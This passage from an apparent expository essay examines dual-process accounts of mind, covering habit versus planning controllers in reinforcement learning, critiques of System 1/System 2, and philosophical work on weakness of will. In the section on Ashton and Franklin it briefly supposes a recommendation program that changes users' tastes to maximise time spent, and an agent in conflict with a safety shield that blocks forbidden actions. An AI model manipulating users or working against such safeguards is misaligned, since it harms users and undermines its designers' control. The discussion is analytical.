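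Timing may be part of the explanation, since the commuter may find the correct answer only after the movement has begun, when stopping has its own disadvantages. The expected value of control can also include the effort of acting on an answer, in addition to the effort of finding it. If resisting a habit takes effort, giving in can be the better choice even for someone who knows what she should do. But a theory that can always add another penalty will fit any behaviour. To be informative, it needs a separate measure of effort, such as how much money people will give up to avoid resisting the habit. Even with that measure, a habit that takes effort to resist is more like a competing controller than a rough estimate of what to do.

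### Deciding how to decide

An agent that calculates whether to plan spends time on that calculation. It could first calculate whether doing so is worthwhile, and so on without end. This regress threatens the whole account, since arbitration is meant to save effort. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, treated the regress as a problem of dividing limited resources between solving a problem and deciding how to solve it. This makes the difficulty manageable, but the agent still has to find a good division.

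One reply is that calculating whether to plan can take very little computation. In the speed-accuracy model, a short formula gives the value of exact information, so the agent can tell whether planning is worthwhile without running the planner. Limiting the number of systems, as Milli and colleagues propose, also reduces the computation. But Kool and colleagues doubt that an explicit calculation of this kind can escape the regress. They propose that model-free learning adjusts the value of each controller according to the rewards and effort that followed its use, just as it adjusts the value of pressing a lever. The agent then stops the regress by looking up which controller has worked better in the present task.

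An agent that chooses between planning and habit by comparing their cached values can choose wrongly when those values go out of date. Suppose planning earned 5 points, after a deduction for the computation it uses, and habit earned 5.2, so the agent came to rely on habit. The task then changed, and planning would now earn 8. If the agent never plans, its stored value for planning stays at 5, so it needs to try planning occasionally, even when its stored values favour habit.

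## Objections to dividing minds and machines into two systems

An agent can choose between planning and habit only if the two are separate controllers. Many psychologists similarly divide human thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Critics regard such divisions as artificial. If they are right, some apparent conflicts between controllers may come from a single process that ran longer in one case than in another.

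Everyone agrees that some answers come faster than others. A dual-system theory also claims that speed occurs together with several other properties because distinct mechanisms produce fast and slow answers. A fast answer should also take little effort, arise automatically and be hard to adapt to new circumstances, while a slow answer should have the opposite properties. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) lists ten pairs of properties that psychologists commonly associate with the two kinds of thinking.

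### Properties that come apart

Keren and Schul (2009) questioned whether the properties used to distinguish the two systems really occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) pointed out that six either-or properties can combine in 64 ways, but a strict two-system theory allows only two of them. In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) considered four properties: whether a process is intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient. These can combine in 16 ways, and the theory again allows only two.

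One of Melnikoff and Bargh's examples is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. According to *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a forum post that discusses their paper, they call this first answer uncontrollable because no experiment has gotten people to think of, say, 8 or 13 cents instead. But the answer is also intentional, since it comes to mind only if a person is trying to solve the puzzle. A strict two-system theory doesn't allow an answer to be both uncontrollable and intentional.

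Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argued that a single process could produce both kinds of answer. In their view, intuition and deliberation both apply rules, and an apparent conflict between systems is a conflict between rules. They used a 1983 experiment in which people judged whether a conclusion followed logically from two premises. The table shows how often people accepted the conclusion.

| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
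|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

In a reasoning experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. One of the invalid arguments was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Both logic and belief clearly influenced people's answers, but a single process that considers both could produce the same results. Evans and Stanovich concede that a conflict between logic and belief shows only that there are two influences on people's answers, not two processes.

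### Learning systems as bundles of parts

These objections can also be raised against model-free and model-based control, despite their exact definitions. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, argue that each consists of separable parts. To plan, an agent has to identify its goal, search its model for a way to reach that goal and then carry out the plan. If any of these steps fails, the agent may look insensitive to outcome devaluation, even if it has no habit. Conversely, a model-free learner that remembers recent events, or stores separate values for different contexts, can adjust so quickly that it seems to plan.

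The two kinds of control may also share parts. Both need some way to turn an experience, such as eating a slice of apple, into a number, and both need a rule for choosing between actions once they have values. A drug that made people choose more randomly would therefore affect both. A learner can also use a model of the task without planning, for example to work out which earlier choice led to a reward. So even if a treatment makes people "more model-based", we learn little about what has changed.

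Some behaviour depends on recognising the current situation, a process that neither label covers. After a lever stops delivering food and an animal gives up pressing it, the animal can return to its old rate very quickly once food is available again. A single cached value would have to rise as slowly as it fell. An animal that stores one value for when the lever works and another for when it doesn't only has to recognise which situation it is in.

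Collins and Cockburn accept that the brain has separable processes, but they think it has more than two and that these interact in ways other than competing for control. Values computed by planning appear in the striatum's error signals, which suggests such interaction. Under Collins and Cockburn's argument, the rat lesion studies are still evidence of more than one process, but it is less certain that each damaged region contains a complete controller.

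### A narrower theory of two processes

Evans and Stanovich reply that critics have attacked a theory that hardly anyone holds. They accept that the properties often don't occur together, and have dropped the terms System 1 and System 2 because these suggest exactly two systems in the brain. They now distinguish two types of process by their defining features. A Type 1 process runs by itself once something triggers it. A Type 2 process needs working memory, the limited store that holds information while a person uses it. It also lets people imagine a situation without confusing it with what they believe. Speed and the other properties tend to accompany one type or the other, but don't define it.

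Type 1 includes innate responses, emotional reactions and heavily practised skills, so this theory does not describe just two controllers either. A pigeon's approach to a lit key and a rat's habit of pressing a lever would both be Type 1, although different mechanisms produce them.

For evidence, Evans and Stanovich point to experiments that affect one type of thinking and not the other. When people judge arguments under time pressure or while memorising something, they become less logical and more influenced by belief. If the task had only become harder, one would expect more random guessing. Brain scans show that different regions are active when people follow logic than when they follow belief. More intelligent people are also better at resisting the influence of belief, but only when told to reason logically.

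A single process could also explain why people rely more on belief under time pressure. If the process always evaluated whether a conclusion was believable before checking its logic, interrupting it would increase reliance on belief. Evans and Stanovich anticipate a similar reply, that one system falls back on easier rules, but find it implausible given the evidence as a whole.

Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, also replied to Melnikoff and Bargh in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018). In 2021, however, De Neys concluded in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* that no good evidence could decide between one process and two, and that psychologists should move on from the question. Dewey replied in a commentary that the question matters if it is framed as whether thought implements one type of algorithm or two. De Neys answered in *Analytic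 Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models Debate* that reframing the debate was unlikely to make it easier to settle.

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) later criticises both sides, rejecting the assumption that some answers are available only through deliberation. In some experiments, people answer a problem immediately, under time pressure and often while memorising something, and then answer it again with as much time as they want. Those who solve puzzles like the bat and ball on the second attempt have often given the right answer on the first. This also suggests that "10 cents" is a less inevitable first thought than Melnikoff and Bargh imply. In one large study by Lawson and colleagues, limiting deliberation lowered accuracy on a range of such problems only from 62% to 52%. De Neys acknowledges that no experiment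 can rule out a little deliberation before the first answer, but deliberation seems to correct intuition less often than the standard theory suggests.

He also points out that the standard theory is circular. It holds that people start to deliberate when their intuitive answer conflicts with the deliberate one, but they can't detect this conflict until they have deliberated. Arbitration by uncertainty has a similar problem, because it requires the planner's estimate to determine whether to use that estimate. The speed-accuracy model avoids this because its arbitration uses only the cached values.

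If intuition can produce both answers, a clash between them could prompt deliberation. There is some evidence that people notice such clashes. Suppose drawing a red marble wins a prize, and one tray has 1 red marble out of 10 while another has 9 out of 100. Many people choose the larger tray, although the smaller one gives a better chance. On problems like this, people who give the wrong answer tend to be slower and less confident than on versions where intuition and logic agree, such as one with 11 red marbles in the larger tray. This remains true when they have little opportunity to deliberate.

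### Habit as a head start

Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, show how habits and goals could conflict within a single decision. In their model, a preference for each action builds up over a series of small steps until one preference passes a threshold of 1. Habit determines where each preference starts, and goals determine how fast it grows. With two actions, the rules are

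P₀ = H

Pₜ = 0.99Pₜ₋₁ − 0.03P′ₜ₋₁ + Vₜ

P₀ is the starting preference for an action, and H is the strength of a habit built from repetition alone. Pₜ is the preference after step t, and P′ is the preference for the other action, which slightly weakens this one. At each step, the agent considers one goal, such as food or rest, and V is how well it expects the action to serve that goal. It considers important and attainable goals more often.

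Suppose a rat can press a lever or rest. After moderate training, its preferences start at 0.75 for pressing and 0.05 for resting. After long training, they start at 0.98 for pressing and 0.02 for resting. While the rat wants food, thinking of food adds 0.6 to its preference for pressing, so it presses at the first step in both cases.

Once the food has become unpleasant, the rat stops considering it. Suppose each step now adds an average of 0.05 to pressing and 0.25 to resting. If we leave out the two small corrections, the moderately trained rat's preference for resting reaches 1.05 at the fourth step, when pressing is only at 0.95, so the rat rests. The overtrained rat's preference for pressing reaches 1.03 at the first step, so it presses. A strong habit leaves the goals too little time to change the outcome, and nothing in the model compares the two influences or decides which should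 be in control.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 agents with either 40 or 240 training trials. After 40 trials, devaluation sharply reduced pressing compared with agents for which the food kept its value. After 240, pressing fell almost equally in both groups. The model also reproduced the finding that rats with two levers for two foods stay sensitive to devaluation. Simulated agents with two levers divided their practice between them, so neither habit's strength rose much above 0.5.

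In the model, pressing can still seem useful after the food becomes worthless because the agent sometimes considers goals that neither action can serve, such as finding a mate in an empty cage. It never becomes quite certain that pressing is useless for these goals, because it gradually discounts old experience. If the discount rate is below about 5% per trial, the agent stays sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Above about 15%, it becomes insensitive after moderate training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people have a low rate because they know that the keys in an experiment won't serve their other goals, which could explain why long practice fails to make people insensitive. This explanation is ingenious, but no one has measured the rate independently.

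The model fits the errors people make under time pressure, since people forced to choose early do so while the habitual response is still ahead. It also predicts that even the habitual response will take longer after devaluation, because food no longer helps it reach the threshold. The speed-accuracy model does not predict this slowing, so measuring response times after devaluation would be a good way to test between the two models.

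Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their model is better than models with an arbitrator, and they note that choices alone could hardly distinguish it from a weighted average of habit and planning. The model also does not explain why activity near the front of the brain tracks the reliability of each controller. Although it has only one decision process, it still learns in two ways, from repetition and from outcomes, so it is more an argument against an arbitrator than against a division between habit and goals.

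### Divisions in code and in behaviour

AlphaGo Zero's code separates the fast policy from the search, so researchers don't need to infer two processes from a cluster of properties. But the objections still apply to what people conclude from this division. The fast policy may also plan, as some chess and Sokoban networks do without a search routine. The search also relies on the network's evaluations, much as planning and habit may share parts in the brain.

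Describing a language model as "two systems" is an interpretation of what one network does. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's objection applies almost literally, since the same procedure writes both an immediate answer and a chain of thought. The properties used to distinguish the two systems also don't always occur together, as when reasoning appears in answers meant to be immediate. One experimental design gives each mode its own feed-forward blocks, so the division is partly built into the code.

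Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, apply the psychological distinction to machines. They compare a trained model-free agent to System 1 because it looks up an action for the present situation without reflecting. They argue that such an agent can still act intentionally, because people often act intentionally out of habit and the agent's reward gives it something like an aim. For example, a recommendation program that maximises the time users spend on it might intend to change their tastes, if maximising that time requires it.

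They describe the psychological debate at length and warn that a program gains no scientific support from resembling System 1 or System 2. They also admit that it seems contradictory for an agent to intend an outcome it cannot predict, and suggest judging its intentions together with the environment in which it learned.

Their argument about intention may hold, but the label "System 1" adds little to it. Here the label means only that the agent does not plan when it acts. The agent has no slower process to override its policy, which usually stays fixed after training, whereas an animal's habits continue to change. They also say that a model-based agent can end up with a policy that it simply looks up.

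Ashton and Franklin also discuss a safety device called a shield, which blocks forbidden actions and often uses a model of the world to identify them. They suggest that the shield could count as a second system inside the agent. Its blocking would then be a clear case of interference, but its rules come from the designer, not the agent's reward. A conflict between agent and shield is therefore like the one between the parts of the delivery robot that earn points for different things.

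### Evidence for two controllers

Separate training, in which an experience changes one process but not the other, is one of three kinds of evidence that would justify counting two controllers instead of one. The value-free dopamine signal in the tail of the mouse striatum suggests a separate way of learning. But separate learning does not guarantee separate control. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the habit and goal components are trained separately but still contribute to a single decision.

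The evidence for two systems is stronger if each can be damaged without impairing the other. Damage that impairs only slow, careful answers is weak evidence, because a single process would also fail first on the hardest problems. The lesion studies in rats show that either system can be impaired alone. AlphaGo Zero meets only half of this test, because its network can play without the search but the search needs the network. In a language model, researchers would have to find one set of weights whose removal impairs reasoned answers but not immediate ones, and another whose removal does the opposite. If they found only the first set, those weights might just help the model use long texts.

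The third kind is a separate response to new information, which outcome devaluation tests for. A single process could also produce this difference if habit sets its starting point and new information changes only the steps that follow. Suppose a language model trained to choose the blue door for silver coins still prefers blue in instant mode after the coins lose their value. That preference would need support from one of the other tests to count as evidence for two controllers. If the two modes always learned, failed and adjusted together, it would be simpler to describe them as one controller that sometimes has more time.

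## Conflicting desires or conflicting beliefs about means

Two controllers can be separate and still serve the same end. Desires, however, can conflict even when a person has all the facts. For example, a woman with one free evening might want both to visit her sister and to finish a novel. She knows how long each would take and how much she would enjoy it, but she can't do both.

On another day, she wants only to reach the airport as early as possible. She is inclined to believe that the train will be fastest because it always has been, but she has also read that engineers have closed the line. Her two beliefs about how to get there can't both be right, and she could check the timetable to find out which one to drop.

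If controllers trained by one reward conflict like the two desires, the agent gives up something it wants whichever controller it follows. If they conflict like the two beliefs, the agent only has to find out which controller is wrong.

### Cached values as beliefs

The mathematics of reinforcement learning favours the belief reading, since a planner and a caching controller estimate the same total future reward. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada describes the reward function as the agent's aims and the learned values as predictions of reward. Sripada compares these values to the probabilities a person assigns to events. Experience can change the values but not the reward function, just as it can change the probabilities but not the rule that scores their accuracy.

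A common rule for scoring forecasts squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, another gives 20%, and the day stays dry. Their penalties are 0.81 and 0.04. The forecasters disagree, but they have the same aim, and their scores over many days will show who forecasts better. The cache and the planner can be scored the same way. If the cache values a lever press at 5, the planner values it at 0, and the pellet turns out to be worthless, their squared errors are 25 and 0.

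Arbitration by uncertainty also fits this reading, since it makes sense to follow the more reliable of two estimates. The woman with the free evening can't choose between her desires by asking which is more accurate.

However, it is hard to say what a cached value would be a belief about. After the illness, the rat's belief that the lever brings pellets is still true, but the rat wants pellets less. The cached value contains no information about pellets, so at most it could be a belief that pressing the lever brings five units of reward. It could equally be a leftover from when the rat liked pellets.

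Cached values also respond to evidence differently from beliefs. When the commuter reads that her office has moved, she can immediately work out that she needs a different route, a different car park and perhaps an earlier start. A cached value changes only through real or simulated experience of the action, and the animal cannot combine it with other facts to reach new conclusions.

The philosopher Fred Dretske's theory suggests another way to describe the rat. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) explains it with a bird that learns to peck at red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are present, and the bird learns to peck in that state because it is a good sign of pellets. For Dretske, the state then counts as a belief that red pellets are there. On this theory, the rat would believe that the lever is present. The cached value would help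 connect this belief to pressing, rather than being a second belief that contradicts the planner's.

### Cached values as desires

A state can also be classified by what it does. Haas's *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* describes a common theory on which desiring something means tending to be motivated to do what one believes will bring it about. A strong cached value moves a rat to press a lever even after the rat has learned that the pellets are bad. A state that moves an agent to act and persists despite correction looks more like a desire than a mistaken belief.

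But on this theory a desire should also lead the agent to use other means. If a barrier blocked the lever and the rat knew that pulling a chain would lower it, a desire for the lever to go down would give the rat a reason to pull the chain. A cached value for pressing would not, because it applies only to pressing. Similarly, some of Hershberger's chicks learned to reach the cup by walking away from it but later went back to chasing it. A desire for the food, together with what they had learned, should have kept them walking away.

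The desire reading may be more plausible for some kinds of conflict than for others. In *Self-Control as Hybrid Skill*, Mylopoulos and Pacherie distinguish "hot" forces, such as temptations and urges, from "cold" routines that familiar surroundings trigger. In one of their examples, Joseph leaves work intending to stop at the dry cleaner, follows his usual route and remembers the errand only at his front door. He had no desire to skip the dry cleaner. Smoking can involve both kinds, because a smoker may crave nicotine and also light a cigarette out of routine. The Pavlovian pull towards food is closer to a hot force, while a well-practised key press in a laboratory is closer to a cold one.

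A different theory of desire, by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, counts against the desire reading. As Haas explains it, a person desires something intrinsically, or for its own sake, if her reward system treats it as a reward. She can still have conflicting desires, because her reward system may treat both food and rest as rewards. But if both controllers learn from that system, they serve the same desires, so a conflict between them must come from how each one pursues those desires.

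This objection depends on the assumption of a single reward system, which is a simplification. The theory also ties desire closely to reward, although the two can differ in a planner that has to learn which outcomes bring reward. Suppose a robot earns reward for delivering parcels to customers, and every customer in training has a red door. Its planner might assign value to red doors and send the robot looking for them. Judged by its role, this is a desire for red doors, but on Schroeder's theory it is a mistake about what brings reward, which deliveries to customers with blue doors would correct.

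### States that are neither

The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the term "alief" for automatic responses that are neither beliefs nor desires. A visitor on a glass walkway above a canyon may believe it is safe and want to stay, yet still tremble and edge back. Gendler attributes this to an alief that links an impression (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and an impulse (to get off) through association. The alief isn't irrational in the way a contradictory belief would be, because it isn't supposed to depend on evidence.

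Habit fits this description fairly well. The sight of the lever makes the rat inclined to press it, whatever the rat knows about pellets. But critics doubt that alief is a distinct kind of state. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that if an alief has content that can be true or false, it is hard to distinguish from a belief, and if it is only a chain of associations, it cannot explain the behaviour it was meant to explain. Other critics see no reason to treat the impression, the feeling and the impulse as one state. Reinforcement learning partly answers the second half of Mandelbaum's objection, since a stored number or a practised connection can produce an action without representing any fact about its outcome. But this explanation works just as well without the term "alief".

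Butlin's account helps to separate habits that serve a goal from those that merely persist. In this account, a system is an agent if it learns to choose outputs because of what they lead to over a series of interactions. An image classifier doesn't qualify, because training corrects each label separately and no label affects which image comes next. Model-free learners qualify, as do planners that learn their own models, because later rewards shape which actions they choose.

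Butlin attributes goals to the whole system, which acquires them through its history of learning. A planner and a caching controller in one animal would therefore share a goal and pursue it by different methods, which supports the view that they conflict in their beliefs about means. A habit built from repetition doesn't meet Butlin's condition by itself, because it strengthens regardless of what the action achieves.

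Butlin also considers a program that learns only to copy a trained agent's choices. It isn't an agent even if it behaves identically, because nothing in its training depended on what the actions achieved. The move probabilities in AlphaGo Zero's network come close to this case because they imitate the search, though the same network also learns from wins and losses. Language models trained only to predict text don't count as agents either. Their predictions during training don't affect the text that follows, so they can't learn to choose a word for its effect on what comes later. Reinforcement learning on whole answers can teach this, so Butlin's objection is weaker for current reasoning models.

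### Weakness of will

Philosophers have long debated a human version of this problem, weakness of will, which many of them define as intentionally acting against one's own judgement of what would be best. It should be impossible if people always do what they judge best. Haas (2014), in *Weakness of Will*, traced it to poor interactions among the Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed controllers. These interactions produce several kinds of weakness that a person can't tell apart by introspection.

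In Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a discussion among six philosophers and psychologists, Haas explains two such approaches. In both, the choice is guided by the controller that probably predicts value most accurately, even if another controller assigns a higher value to a different option. If judgements about what is best come from the planning controller, a person can judge one action better but do another when a different controller guides the choice.

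Habitual weakness occurs when a familiar situation has changed but habit still has the better track record. Haas applies this to an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who realises in bed that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed and sleep, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. Haas suggests that brushing has a high cached value from all the nights when it was worth doing.

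The other kind happens during planning. A dinner guest considers whether to take more dessert, and the planner starts working out the consequences of taking it and of declining. The dessert is so attractive that a Pavlovian response cuts off the branch for declining before the planner has evaluated it. The guest can foresee the embarrassment of taking more but has no alternative left to compare it with. Haas notes that the guest need not be hasty or impulsive, since a person can calmly carry out the one remaining plan.

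Neither explanation requires a second set of desires. In the first, the agent relies on an estimate that is usually good, and in the second, the planner compares too few options. Zina Ward objects in the same discussion that this account counts too many actions as weak-willed. A driver who means to go to a friend's party but heads for work on autopilot is acting from habit, but she is absent-minded rather than weak-willed. To exclude such cases, the account needs to add that the person still judges the other action better while acting. This is difficult for Haas, who holds in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* that the losing controllers switch off after arbitration. Davidson's planner could have produced the judgment that he should stay in bed before he got up, but it is less clear how he could still hold that judgment as he walked to the bathroom.

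### Competing goals instead of competing controllers

Moors (2020), in *Towards a goal-directed account of weak-willed behavior*, proposes that goal-directed processes cause most weak-willed behaviour as well as most sensible behaviour. Moors argues that these processes can be automatic, as habits are, so the two often run side by side and the goal-directed one should normally win. The usual theory treats habit as automatic and planning as slow, so that habit takes over when a person is tired or hurried.

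On this view, a smoker who wants to quit has conflicting goals, such as protecting her health and relieving stress. She may smoke even if she cares more about her health. Suppose relief is worth 4 to her and a cigarette has a 0.9 chance of providing it, for an expected value of 3.6. Avoiding serious illness is worth 20, but she thinks skipping this cigarette has only a 0.1 chance of making the difference, for an expected value of 2. Her desires conflict, but she smokes because of how likely she thinks each action is to work, and she may be wrong about that.

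Moors points to the failed attempts to produce habits in people, and adds that apparent habits may serve a goal the experimenter overlooked. If people under stress keep eating after they are full, they may be eating to feel calmer. This is a good objection to some devaluation tests, as the snack experiments showed. But applying it to every case would make the theory impossible to refute, because one can always suppose another goal, especially if people can be unaware of it.

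The tooth-brushing example shows the difficulty. In the Brains Blog discussion, Moors suggests that Davidson gets up to prevent tooth decay, so a long-term goal outweighs the comfort of bed and he is strong-willed. Haas replies that brushing serves a goal, but that Davidson need not represent this goal when he acts. For Moors, the action is goal-directed only if he represents the goal, though perhaps unconsciously. They agree that part of their dispute is over terminology. An imagined case can't settle the rest, but an experiment could if it removed every plausible benefit of the old action. The experiment by Hardwick and colleagues comes close, since it is hard to see what goal people's errors under time pressure served.

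Sripada raises a similar problem with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of colour words, such as "red" printed in blue. Moors describes this as a conflict between a long-standing goal of reading words and a temporary goal of following instructions. Sripada points out that the tendency to read still causes errors after two hundred trials, whereas people stop naming ink colours as soon as the experimenter gives them a different task. Moors replies that the theory explains which goals people choose, and that success also depends on other things, such as the ability to ignore words. But if people can't drop the goal of reading even when they have good reason to, that goal is hard to distinguish from a habit.

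### Resisting one's strongest desire

If controllers can have conflicting desires, a person might be able to resist the strongest one while still feeling it. Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, explains why this is puzzling. According to a widely accepted principle, a person who most wants to do something and believes she is free to do it will do it if she does anything intentionally. Sally is on a diet when a waiter brings the dessert cart. If she most wants the pie, the principle implies that she will eat it without trying to stop herself. If she most wants to keep to her diet, she will do that and needs no willpower.

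Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith propose that self-control of this kind is not something a person does. As Sally looks at the pie, she may find herself thinking of it as a lump of fat, which weakens her desire to eat it. She doesn't produce this thought intentionally, so it doesn't require a stronger desire. Sripada accepts that this happens but objects that willpower usually feels like active effort.

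Alfred Mele's solution allows self-control to be an intentional act. Ian is watching golf on television when he should be painting a shed. He wants to watch more than he wants to paint, but telling himself to get up doesn't compete directly with watching, because he can do both at once. He only needs to want to give himself the order more than he wants to keep quiet. The order may shift his attention to the shed and change which desire is stronger. Sripada objects that people can also hold out for long periods without first giving in, while the unwanted desire remains the strongest.

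Sripada's own solution divides motivation between a deliberative and an emotional system. Only the deliberative system can start the mental processes that block a desire. Sally's fairly weak judgement that she should avoid the pie can therefore start a process that blocks her much stronger desire to eat it, somewhat as pressing a small switch can stop a heavy machine.

Haas objects that this theory doesn't explain how the two systems produce one action, and argues that arbitration removes the possibility Sripada wants to defend. Suppose Sally's habitual controller assigns a value of 8 to eating the pie and 3 to refusing it, while her planner assigns 2 to eating and 6 to refusing. If the planner is probably more accurate, it takes control and she refuses. The value of 8 no longer counts, so refusing is now what she most wants. If the habitual controller wins instead, the planner switches off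 and can't stop her from eating. Either way, she acts on her strongest remaining desire. Haas concludes that people can control very strong desires but never the strongest one.

This conclusion depends partly on when one identifies the strongest desire. Before arbitration, the pie had the highest value, so in an ordinary sense Sally resisted what attracted her most. The conclusion also depends on the winning controller taking complete control. Haas cites Lee and colleagues in support, but their model gives the more reliable controller more weight while the other still has some influence. With weights of 0.7 for the planner and 0.3 for habit, eating is worth 3.8 and refusing 5.1. Sally refuses while still attracted to the pie, which better fits the feeling of effort. She still chooses the action with the highest combined value, so the principle holds, but she acts against one controller's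 strong preference.

Haas's argument also bears on the choice between beliefs and desires. An arbitrator that ignores the value of 8 because it comes from the less accurate controller treats that value as a prediction. Haas proposes replacing the everyday idea of desire with reward and value, and the arbitration principle makes sense of this proposal only if values can be more or less accurate.

### Testing each case

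One way to compare the cases is to test whether correct information removes the disagreement and, if it doesn't, whether further training on the same reward does. Information should normally correct a false belief, while training should correct an estimate that only experience can update. If neither removes the disagreement, conflicting desires become a more plausible explanation.

| Case | Does correct information remove the disagreement? | Does further training? | What this suggests |
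|---|---|---|---|
| A rat with an outdated cached value | No | Yes, if it presses and gets the bad pellets | An outdated estimate |
| A rat with a habit built from repetition | No | Only if it does something else in the same situation | Neither a belief nor a desire |
| People responding under time pressure | Not at once, but more time to respond does | Unknown, because the new practice was too short | An old response that is ready first |
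| Pigeons whose pecks cancel food | Unknown, because they may not have learned the rule | Not in most of the birds | A push towards food, somewhat like a desire |
| Actor and critic | Not until the actor is trained further | Usually, unless the actor is stuck at a local peak | Incomplete learning |
| AlphaGo Zero's network and search | Not until the network is trained on the search's result | Yes, where the network can tell the positions apart | A rougher estimate |
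| A language model's instant and reasoned answers | Sometimes, as when a list of criteria improved safety judgements | On familiar questions, if it imitates good answers; untested with a devalued reward | Usually unfinished reasoning |

The evidence on rats is less clear than the table suggests. Moors cites a review by Hogarth which found that habitual drug seeking in animals stops quickly once the devalued drug returns. This would be expected if the animals were correcting an outdated cached value. But the planner might instead have regained control, in which case the cached value could have stayed high without affecting behaviour.

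A tendency can persist despite new information and training without being a desire. In a well-known illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after a person has measured them many times. The network that can't distinguish two types of chess position has a similar problem, since it gives the same answer for both.

The pigeons are the best candidates for a real conflict of desires, but the table can't show whether they want to peck or only tend to. An experimenter could test this by putting a clear screen in front of the lit key and giving the bird a chain that removes the screen. With the screen in place, the bird would see the light but couldn't peck the key, so it would collect all its food. If it learned to pull the chain and then pecked, it would be using a new means to do something that loses it food, as we would expect if it wanted to peck. If it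 pecked only when the key was already within reach, a fixed response to the light would explain its behaviour just as well.
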